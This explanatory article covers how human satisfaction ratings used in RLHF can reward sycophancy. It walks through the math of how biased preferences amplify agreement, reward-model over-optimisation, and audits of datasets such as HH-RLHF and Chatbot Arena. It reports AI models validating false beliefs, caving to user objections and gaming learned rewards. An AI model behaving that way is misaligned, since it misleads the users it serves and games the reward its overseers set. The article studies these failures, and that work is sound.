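# Human satisfaction ratings as a training reward: bias, sycophancy and the evidence for distrusting them

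## How user ratings become a training reward, and three claims about them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Their developers train them further to give answers that people want. Part of this training relies on human approval. People compare answers, click a thumbs-up or keep using the product, and the developer turns those reactions into a score and trains the model to raise it. Many researchers suspect that this method also rewards sycophancy, which is, roughly, telling users what they would like to hear.

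Suppose a user writes that people use only ten per cent of their brains and asks for a comment. One answer agrees and adds a fluent paragraph about untapped potential. Another explains that the figure is a myth and that scans show activity throughout the brain. The user picks the first. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) assembled 266 misconceptions for a test of this kind, which compared answers that convincingly endorse a misconception with answers that correct it.

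The developer stores the user's choice as a row of preference data containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The row doesn't include the reason for the choice. The user may have liked that the answer agreed with them, liked how it was written, or not known enough to choose better. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let its raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

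Developers then use tens of thousands of such rows to train a reward model (sometimes called a preference model), a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably choose. In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

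OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described an influential early version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors first wrote good answers for a model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and a reward model trained on the rankings scored the answers in place of human raters. One user's choice about the ten per cent myth has almost no effect by itself, but if many people choose answers that agree with them over answers that correct them, the reward model can come to score agreement highly, including on subjects that no rater ever saw.

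### Who judges, when, and what they can check

A satisfaction signal is any measure of how much a person liked an answer. Developers collect several kinds, and some of the people who provide them are much better placed than others to notice a false answer.

Paid raters have the most time and the most guidance. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the rater had to guess what a stranger had wanted. OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

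Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, held the conversation themselves and chose at every turn which of two answers to continue from, so the person judging was also the person who had asked. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and Bai and colleagues report that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Lambert says it is still an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers. He credits the question to the RLHF researcher John Schulman and gives sycophancy as the reason for asking it. A user who believes the ten per cent myth has a stake in it that a stranger judging the answers would not have.

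Volunteers supply the votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues set up to rank models by popular preference (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, may continue the conversation, and then votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, which keeps a model's reputation from influencing it. Voters also know what their question was for, which contractors often do not. They can look things up but don't have to, and people who ask because they don't know the answer are badly placed to spot a wrong one.

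Ordinary users of a chat product give a thumbs-up during or at the end of a conversation. They usually have no second answer to compare, so they judge the answer by their own standard, which can change. Chen and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters became more likely to call both answers bad even when the models had not changed, while their rankings of the same models stayed fairly steady.

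Very few users give ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta on the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's messages. About one message in a thousand received a heart. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people were bonding with the AI, and users often gave them to say goodbye. When users give a heart, they can judge the tone and whether the answer fits the request, but it may take weeks to become clear whether the advice was any good.

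Some signals don't require users to click anything. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict whether a user talking to a chatbot character on Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger would write again within ten minutes.

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to groups, gives each group a different version of a model, and compares the totals. Users need not see or judge both versions, because the developer can compare how the groups behave, though some tests also ask for a direct choice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company compares thumbs up and down, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use at this stage. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests of engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. In such a test, a user who leaves still believing the ten per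 cent myth counts as a success if they come back the next day. A/B tests mostly decide which finished model a company releases, whereas a reward model scores single answers during training. Over many releases the effect may be similar, since each new version starts from what pleased users in the last.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or doubt. When the word entered the discussion of AI safety, it implied a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Later work has mostly dropped the motive, which nobody can observe, and identifies sycophancy from the model's answers.

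Even so, researchers apply the word to different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are open or implied. Open agreement with a checkable error, as in the ten per cent case, is the most studied kind and appears in 44 of the papers. Social sycophancy, which is harder to define, means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, even where no factual claim is involved. When Ye and colleagues showed examples to 106 experts, most accepted that siding with a user's position could be sycophantic, whether the model did it openly or by selective framing. The experts reliably agreed about behaviour towards the person only for overt flattery and unwarranted praise, and were divided over softened criticism and a comforting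 tone. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also separates praise from agreement, since a model can praise an argument while rejecting its conclusion, or accept the conclusion without praising the argument.

Agreement is sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or doubt. If a user says that the brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy, the assistant should agree, because the claim is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore label the user's claim before they grade the reply, using categories such as valid, refuted, contested, or a matter of faith or values. Because counting all agreement would penalize the assistant for agreeing with true statements, they count only inappropriate agreement, which is validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that warrants challenge.

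Politeness and warmth should also be distinguished from sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem and asks whether the model likes it too, when the model would otherwise judge it badly. A reply that acknowledges the poem's appeal and then names important flaws is both considerate and independent. A curt "I like the poem" is sycophantic even though it isn't warm.

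*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a test with three conditions: the user gives some cue to a belief, preference or self-image; the reply shifts towards it; and the shift damages the reply's honesty or reasoning, for instance by leaving out a correction. A friendly tone alone doesn't meet the second condition, and sympathy that leaves the substance intact doesn't meet the third. The first condition may be too strict, because a model that calls every essay brilliant is flattering users who gave no cue, unless submitting an essay counts as a cue.

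Common measures of social sycophancy may partly measure courtesy. When Isley and colleagues rewrote blunt human verdicts in more considerate language, keeping the verdict the same in nearly every case, the rewritten versions scored higher on these measures. A finding that people prefer "socially sycophantic" answers may therefore partly reflect a preference for courtesy.

### The three claims and the evidence each needs

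The reliability claim is that satisfaction signals sometimes favour worse answers, so developers cannot trust them alone as a reward. The claim is fairly modest, since it would hold even if ratings favoured the better answer most of the time. Its importance would depend on how often ratings failed and on what subjects. To support it, a study needs a standard of quality independent of the ratings, such as a fact-check or an expert's grade, and needs to show that the ratings sometimes depart from it. Evidence that users generally prefer agreement proves little, because users are often right. The useful evidence comes from cases where the user has been independently shown to be wrong.

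The stronger, causal claim is that training on satisfaction signals makes models more sycophantic than they would otherwise be. This does not follow from the reliability claim, because developers seldom train on one signal. OpenAI describes rewarding its models for correctness, safety, following its written rules of conduct and being liked, with a weight on each. In explaining a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025, it says its main reward signal had previously held sycophancy in check. A biased signal might have no detectable effect on the finished model if its weight is small or a strong signal counteracts it.

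Sycophancy in a model does not prove that ratings caused it. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before reinforcement learning, which suggests that the original training text or the example answers contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider two sources besides human preferences: the written criteria an AI judge uses to score answers in place of people, and the user profiles a deployed assistant receives with the question.

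The causal claim could hold even if every rating were sound. Raters might reward agreement only when the user is right, and so never prefer a worse answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data might still teach a model a broader association between agreement and reward. The model could then get worse by agreeing with users who believe the ten per cent myth.

Testing the causal claim requires a comparison in which only the signal differs. To do this, Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's Llama model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and varied only the weight on predicted heart reactions (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Measuring one model before and after RLHF gives weaker evidence, because several things change at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and often unclear about whether the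 learned reward, the training algorithm or the two together produced the change.

The word "otherwise" is also ambiguous. It could mean without reinforcement learning, or with reinforcement learning on a better signal. RLHF could make a model less sycophantic than it was before and still leave it more sycophantic than if it had been trained on fact-checked comparisons, so researchers have to specify which alternative an experiment tests.

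The incentive claim is that developers gain from sycophancy through engagement and are therefore less willing to correct it. The reasoning comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025): if people prefer an assistant that affirms them and are more willing to use it again, their preferences create "perverse incentives" for developers to train models that flatter. The other two claims could be true in a university laboratory with no customers, but this one applies only to companies. Even a company that profits from flattery might remove it because its staff think it wrong or fear for the company's reputation.

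The "therefore" in the incentive claim is the hardest part to establish. Figures on return visits can show that flattery would be profitable, but not that anyone delayed a correction for that reason. Showing that requires evidence about decisions: which measures a new model had to pass before release, what staff knew about its sycophancy, which remedies they considered, and why they rejected any of them. A company that releases a flattering model because users rated it highly may simply have believed the ratings. That would support the reliability claim but neither support nor weaken the incentive claim.

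## The mathematics of training on biased ratings

The causal claim needs a mechanism by which bias in people's choices becomes bias in the language model. Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work one out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They analyze how people's choices determine the scores that a reward model learns, and how training on those scores changes the language model's answers.

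### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater's chance of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of choosing answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

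To train a reward model, the developer uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that best fit the preference data. If raters choose one answer over another a share p of the time, its score should be higher by the log-odds of p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that 62% of the time, raters prefer an answer that endorses the ten per cent myth about the brain to one that corrects it. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly will score the endorsement about 0.5 higher, because accuracy affects the scores only through raters' choices.

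### How training shifts the answers

Developers rarely train a model on the reward alone, because it may start producing strange text that happens to score well. They usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the model's distribution of answers before this stage of training. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure that is zero when the new distribution matches the old one and grows as the new model assigns more probability to answers that the old one seldom gave. The parameter β (beta) sets the optimisation pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

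The policy that does best on this objective has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. On this account, training reweights answers that the model could already give, so an answer with zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability after training.

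The first theorem follows in a few lines. Let g be any feature of an answer that one can score, such as 1 if it agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of g under the new policy is the base policy's average of g × exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

change in g = covariance of g and exp(β × reward) / Z

where the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together, runs over the base policy's answers. Z is always positive. Training therefore increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreeing answers tend to have a larger exponentiated reward than correcting ones. Nothing in the proof is special to sycophancy, and the same formula covers answer length or the use of bullet points.

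Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores 1.0 and every correction 0.5. At β = 1, the weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for agreement and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 for correction. Multiplying each weight by its base probability gives 0.82 and 1.15, so the new probability of agreement is 0.82 / 1.97, or about 41%. The table shows the same calculation for higher values of β and for a model that initially agrees only 1% of the time.

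| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |

The second model changes much less at first because almost all its answers are corrections, so giving more weight to the rare exceptions has little effect on the total. The shift is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. That product is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is almost immune to this effect. If so, training should do the most damage on questions where the model's answers already varied. The last column of the table is a reason for caution, though, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in both rows, and enough pressure overcomes a low starting rate unless that rate is exactly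 zero.

Under weak pressure the condition becomes simpler. When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers, on prompts where the user is wrong. In the example the gap is 0.5, and the approximation gives a rise of 10.5 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact figure of 11.4. So a little training makes the model more sycophantic if the gap is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative.

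The approximation also applies when a developer adds several rewards together, as OpenAI does, because under weak pressure their gaps add as well. Suppose predicted ratings favour agreement by 0.5 and have a weight of 0.3, while a fact-checking reward favours correction by 0.3 and has a weight of 0.7. The combined gap is 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06, so agreement falls slightly. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the gap is +0.02 and agreement rises.

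Under stronger pressure the average gap can mislead, because the exponential gives most of the influence to the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score very high. If, for example, 5% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0, corrections average only 0.15, and the gap strongly favours agreement. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2, because the few high-scoring corrections then dominate. Similarly, if a handful of flattering answers score extremely well, hard training can increase sycophancy even though corrections score higher on average, and a developer who checked only the average would miss this.

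### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. A larger N means more optimisation pressure.

The theorem for this method closely parallels the first. For each answer, let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. Then

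change in g = N × covariance of g and U^(N−1)

The term U^(N−1) is the chance that none of the other N − 1 draws beats a given answer. Agreement increases if this chance is higher, on average, for agreeing answers than for corrections. This formula describes the procedure exactly, provided that no two answers tie for first place, whereas the formula for β describes an ideal end point that training may only approach.

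Suppose the same model starts with a 30% rate of agreement and every agreeing answer outscores every correction. Best-of-N then returns a correction only if all N draws are corrections, which happens with probability 0.7^N. Agreement rises to 76% with four draws and to more than 99% with sixteen. From a 1% starting rate, it rises to about 4% and 15%. Because only the ranking counts, a score advantage of 0.01 does as much harm here as one of 0.5. Real scores overlap, so the effect would normally be weaker, but a small, consistent bias in a reward model matters more under best-of-N than its size suggests.

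### Which ratings produce a reward gap

Optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues examine the ratings. Only mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, can show whether raters favour agreement. Pairs in which both answers agree or both correct the user give no information about this.

The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, weighting each pair by how often the base policy would produce it. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, this statistic equals the reward gap. A positive statistic then means a positive gap, which leads to more sycophancy under weak pressure.

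Because the statistic averages log-odds, it can disagree with a simple count of votes. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine tenths of mixed pairs. In the remaining tenth, the agreeing answer is very bad, perhaps because it garbles the question, and wins only 1%. Agreement then wins about 54% of all votes. The log-odds are about +0.41 for each ordinary pair and −4.60 for each of the others, so one of the others outweighs eleven ordinary pairs. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction higher on average even though most votes went to agreement.

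A majority for agreement is therefore not enough to produce a positive reward gap. But training can still increase agreement when the average gap is negative. With these scores and a starting rate of 30%, the exact formula shows agreement falling at first, by less than 0.05 percentage points, then rising once β passes about 0.1 and reaching 37% at β = 1. This happens because training quickly makes the dreadful agreeing answers, which caused the negative average, very rare and keeps the ordinary ones, which raters mildly prefer to corrections.

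This bias depends on what the user believes and needn't favour one side of a debate. Raters could prefer answers that tell a policy's opponents it is bound to fail and its supporters it is bound to succeed. Balancing the data between supporters and opponents wouldn't remove the bias, because the reward model would learn from both groups to score agreement higher.

People's choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires log-odds to add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Raters who judge one pair by tone and another by accuracy can easily break this rule. Shapira and colleagues give an artificial example with four answers in which the bias statistic is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that the gap must be positive if the statistic exceeds an allowance for the reward model's average error in predicting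 choices between mixed pairs. If all the choice rates, actual and predicted, lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points makes the allowance 0.22, so a statistic of 0.5 still guarantees a positive gap. An average error of five points raises the allowance to 0.56, and a statistic of 0.5 is then too small to guarantee one.

### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why the statistic might be positive. A rater may reward an answer for supporting the user or sparing them embarrassment, even when the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the agreeing answer because it looks correct. Better instructions might help in the first case, but a rater who believes the ten per cent myth needs a fact-check.

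The second reason leads Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that rewards and models are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers than when independent raters do. Someone who writes a prompt containing a false belief probably holds that belief, so it would affect their ratings too. An independent rater is only as likely to share it as other people are. This gives a possible mechanism for the worry that Lambert traces to Schulman. Using independent raters would do nothing about raters who are kind to strangers, and little about misconceptions that most people hold.

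Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly by having prompt writers and strangers judge the same answers to the same prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a looser comparison, using cases where users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid. On Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers also judged answers to their own messages, the margin was about 3 points. Authorship alone can't account for that difference, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts, models and raters' purposes.

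Instructions to raters may also matter. The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset told annotators to focus on the substance of an answer and to justify their choices in writing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that a language model used to sort the justifications found sycophantic factors in only 1.4% of them. This is weak evidence that the choices were unbiased, since a rater who liked being agreed with would be unlikely to write that down and might not notice it.

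### Imperfect reward models and over-optimisation

Shapira and colleagues prove their theorems for an idealised system, in which the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of scores, and training reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from a finite set of comparisons, and developers stop training well short of any optimum. These approximations introduce errors that can strengthen or counteract the predicted effect.

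A reward model trained on limited data predicts people's choices imperfectly, and a language model trained against it for long enough learns to give answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them. This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for about 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a small reward model. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

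The gold reward under best-of-N followed d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = a / (2b), then declines. Under reinforcement learning it fell more slowly, following d × (a − b × log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. The KL penalty described above did not improve the best trade-off in their set-up and worked much like stopping early.

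Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where patterns from that data no longer hold. Random noise in the scores cannot explain it, because if the small model's score were the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, more optimisation would bring diminishing returns but never a loss. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of a broad link between agreement and reward, and agreement could fail in the same way if the reward model extends that link to mistaken users.

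Collecting more preference data raises the best achievable improvement only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, this improvement grows with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons in the preference data and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so raises the best achievable improvement by only about 40%. The result also implies that developers should increase K only in step with log M. The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The formula fitted well under both best-of-N sampling and the exponential reweighting used in the sycophancy theorems. For the smallest reward models, the square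 root of log M and log M itself fitted the data almost equally well, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M.

Over-optimisation also occurs with direct preference methods, which some developers use to train a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without first training a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

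Over-optimisation and rater bias are different faults. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the labels are correct by definition, and the error arises because the reward model fails to predict them. They note that labels may also differ from what people really want, which their set-up cannot capture. Shapira and colleagues make the opposite simplification: they assume that the reward model predicts raters perfectly but that raters sometimes choose the worse answer. More ratings would help with over-optimisation, since people shown the strange high-scoring answers would mark them down. But if raters share a preference for agreement, more ratings would only measure that preference more precisely, and a developer who judged the finished model by user ratings would see its increased agreement as an improvement.

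### From the theorems to real systems

The theorems hold for every system that meets their conditions, and they define a gap that researchers can measure. They cannot establish whether real rewards favour agreement, or how often, but Shapira and colleagues found positive gaps on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts they tested. The researchers also derive a penalty on agreement that would in theory cancel the effect. The theorems cannot show that biased ratings are the main source of sycophancy in any particular model, because they take the base policy's rate of agreement as given. In the worked example at β = 1, the finished model agrees 41% of the time, but the base policy already agreed 30% of the time.

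That starting rate may account for most of a model's sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares versions of three families of open models saved after each stage of training. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and in the fine-tuning on example answers that follows. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern what a reward adds, but it limits how much of the sycophancy they could explain.

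Sycophancy can also grow during preference training when the labels do not favour agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a language model whose developers published its training data. The rate at which the model abandoned a correct multiple-choice answer after the user objected rose from 12% to 32% during a stage of direct preference training. Yet the chosen answers endorsed the user's stance slightly less often than the rejected ones, 5.9% of the time against 6.4%. Where exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one in only 10.6% of cases, so anyone who computed a mixed-pair bias from those labels would have expected sycophancy to fall.

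Blank and colleagues propose that the source of the answers explains this. In half of the data, a large model had written every chosen answer and a small one every rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model writes better. The large model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs seems to have made OLMo 3 more like the large model in general, including in kinds of conversation that were rare in the data. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped.

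The first theorem is consistent with this result, because the reward implied by such training does favour giving in when a user objects. The step from ratings to reward is harder to apply, because Shapira and colleagues derive the reward on each prompt from people's choices on that same prompt, as if raters had judged every question a user might ask. Training data cover a tiny fraction of those questions, and the model generalises to the rest in ways that the labels may not reveal. The OLMo 3 answers came from AI models and were not ranked by human raters, so the finding does not show that human ratings are harmless. It does mean that a clean audit of preference data cannot guarantee that training on the data is safe, even though an audit can find a lean towards agreement where one exists.

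## What audits of human preference data find

Researchers can test whether real ratings lean towards agreement by labelling the answers in each pair of a published preference dataset and checking which kind people chose. Simply counting how often the chosen answer agreed with the user gives a result that is hard to interpret, because users are often right. The main audits differ mostly in how they deal with this problem.

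### Agreement as one feature among many

Sharma and colleagues ran the early audit that later work usually cites. They drew 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They gave GPT-4 each conversation and had it label which answer had more of each of 23 features, or whether the two were about equal. The features included truthfulness, relevance, politeness, humour and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs.

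The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which predicts the rater's choice from these comparisons:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each weight w measures how much that feature counts when the other features are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the scores. The regression is "Bayesian" in that it starts by assuming every weight is close to zero and moves the weights away from zero only as far as the data support. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs that were not used to fit it, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

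No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects. Its effect remained among the largest when the researchers refitted the regression on six different subsets of the data, and when they left out other features one at a time. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

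In some of these checks, an authoritative tone predicted choices better than agreement did. GPT-4's instructions described such answers as confident or forceful, and as possibly lacking nuance. This matters for the reliability claim because a preference for confidence can add to a preference for agreement. If agreement and confidence each raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, an increase of about 0.24 in log-odds, an answer with both would win about 62% of the time against an otherwise equal answer with neither.

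An answer that endorses a mistake is usually also less truthful, so whether the crowdworkers rewarded such answers depends on how the weight on agreement compares with the weight on truthfulness. The regression can't determine this, because it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. GPT-4 had to decide which answer "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user, which covers both a false belief about vaccines and a wish for a vegetarian recipe.

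Controlling for truthfulness only partly isolates sycophancy in preference data. When a user is right, two answers may both be true while only one confirms the user's point, and a sensible rater might prefer that one. Agreement could therefore get a positive weight even if raters never rewarded agreement with a mistake.

### Validation in requests for advice

Requests for personal advice pose a different problem because they often contain no claim that anyone could check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. It defines a reply as socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much. In one example, a longboarder who has had some bad falls and was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A reply full of tips accepts the user's framing,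 while one saying that the fear is useful challenges it.

The researchers applied their measures to 1,404 advice queries from three preference datasets: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSys and 99 from UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4 instead of people. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as hedges and suggestions in place of instructions. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to recommend coping with a situation when the user could change it.

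Cheng and colleagues class validation and indirect language as matters of expression, and the other two as substance. On these figures, raters favoured a gentler manner but showed no preference for advice that left a doubtful assumption unchallenged. This fits Isley and colleagues' finding that measures of social sycophancy partly measure courtesy.

The published version of the study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say it found significantly higher rates of social sycophancy in the preferred answers across four datasets, but that the differences were small. GPT-4o did the labelling and, in a check on 450 examples, matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on every measure. The check shows that GPT-4o can recognise validation, but not that the validation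 was excessive, which Cheng and colleagues say depends heavily on context. A person grieving for a parent, for example, may need a lot of validation. The study is therefore better evidence that raters like warmth than that they choose worse advice.

### Separating sound claims from mistaken ones

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta published an audit that takes account of whether the user was right. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 examples: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers at a time, so the researchers compared each chosen answer with each rejected answer.

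The grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled the validity of each claim, then rated the reply's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Conversations contained between two and three claims on average, and the researchers classified each conversation by its least valid claim. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

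| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

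Ties were the most common result in every dataset, at 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

These results change how to interpret the earlier audit by Sharma and colleagues, which used the same HH-RLHF data. The HH-RLHF raters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's claim was valid, and much less when it was an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The dataset also has a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena. Suppose users are right in four fifths of a dataset, and raters favour agreement by 15 points when the user is right but have no preference when the user is wrong. The overall margin would be 12 points, and an analyst who ignored validity would conclude that raters favour agreement in general.

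Some of the lean toward agreement in HH-RLHF remains after this control. The margin was 9.8 points on contested factual claims, where a good answer would set out both sides, and 6.7 points on invalid claims from users who had invited criticism. The earlier result therefore probably mixed a reasonable preference for confirming correct users with a smaller preference for siding with users whose claims were contested or invalid.

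Chatbot Arena is harder to explain this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for validation as weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, but the Arena's margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, 23.4 points, is the largest in the table. In one of the researchers' examples of such conversations, a user's landlord ignored black mould until the user's daughter fell ill, and the user plans to ruin the landlord's ratings through multiple accounts. The sycophantic reply says that the landlord "made his choices". A better reply also expresses anger at the landlord, but distinguishes posting an honest review from posting fake ones.

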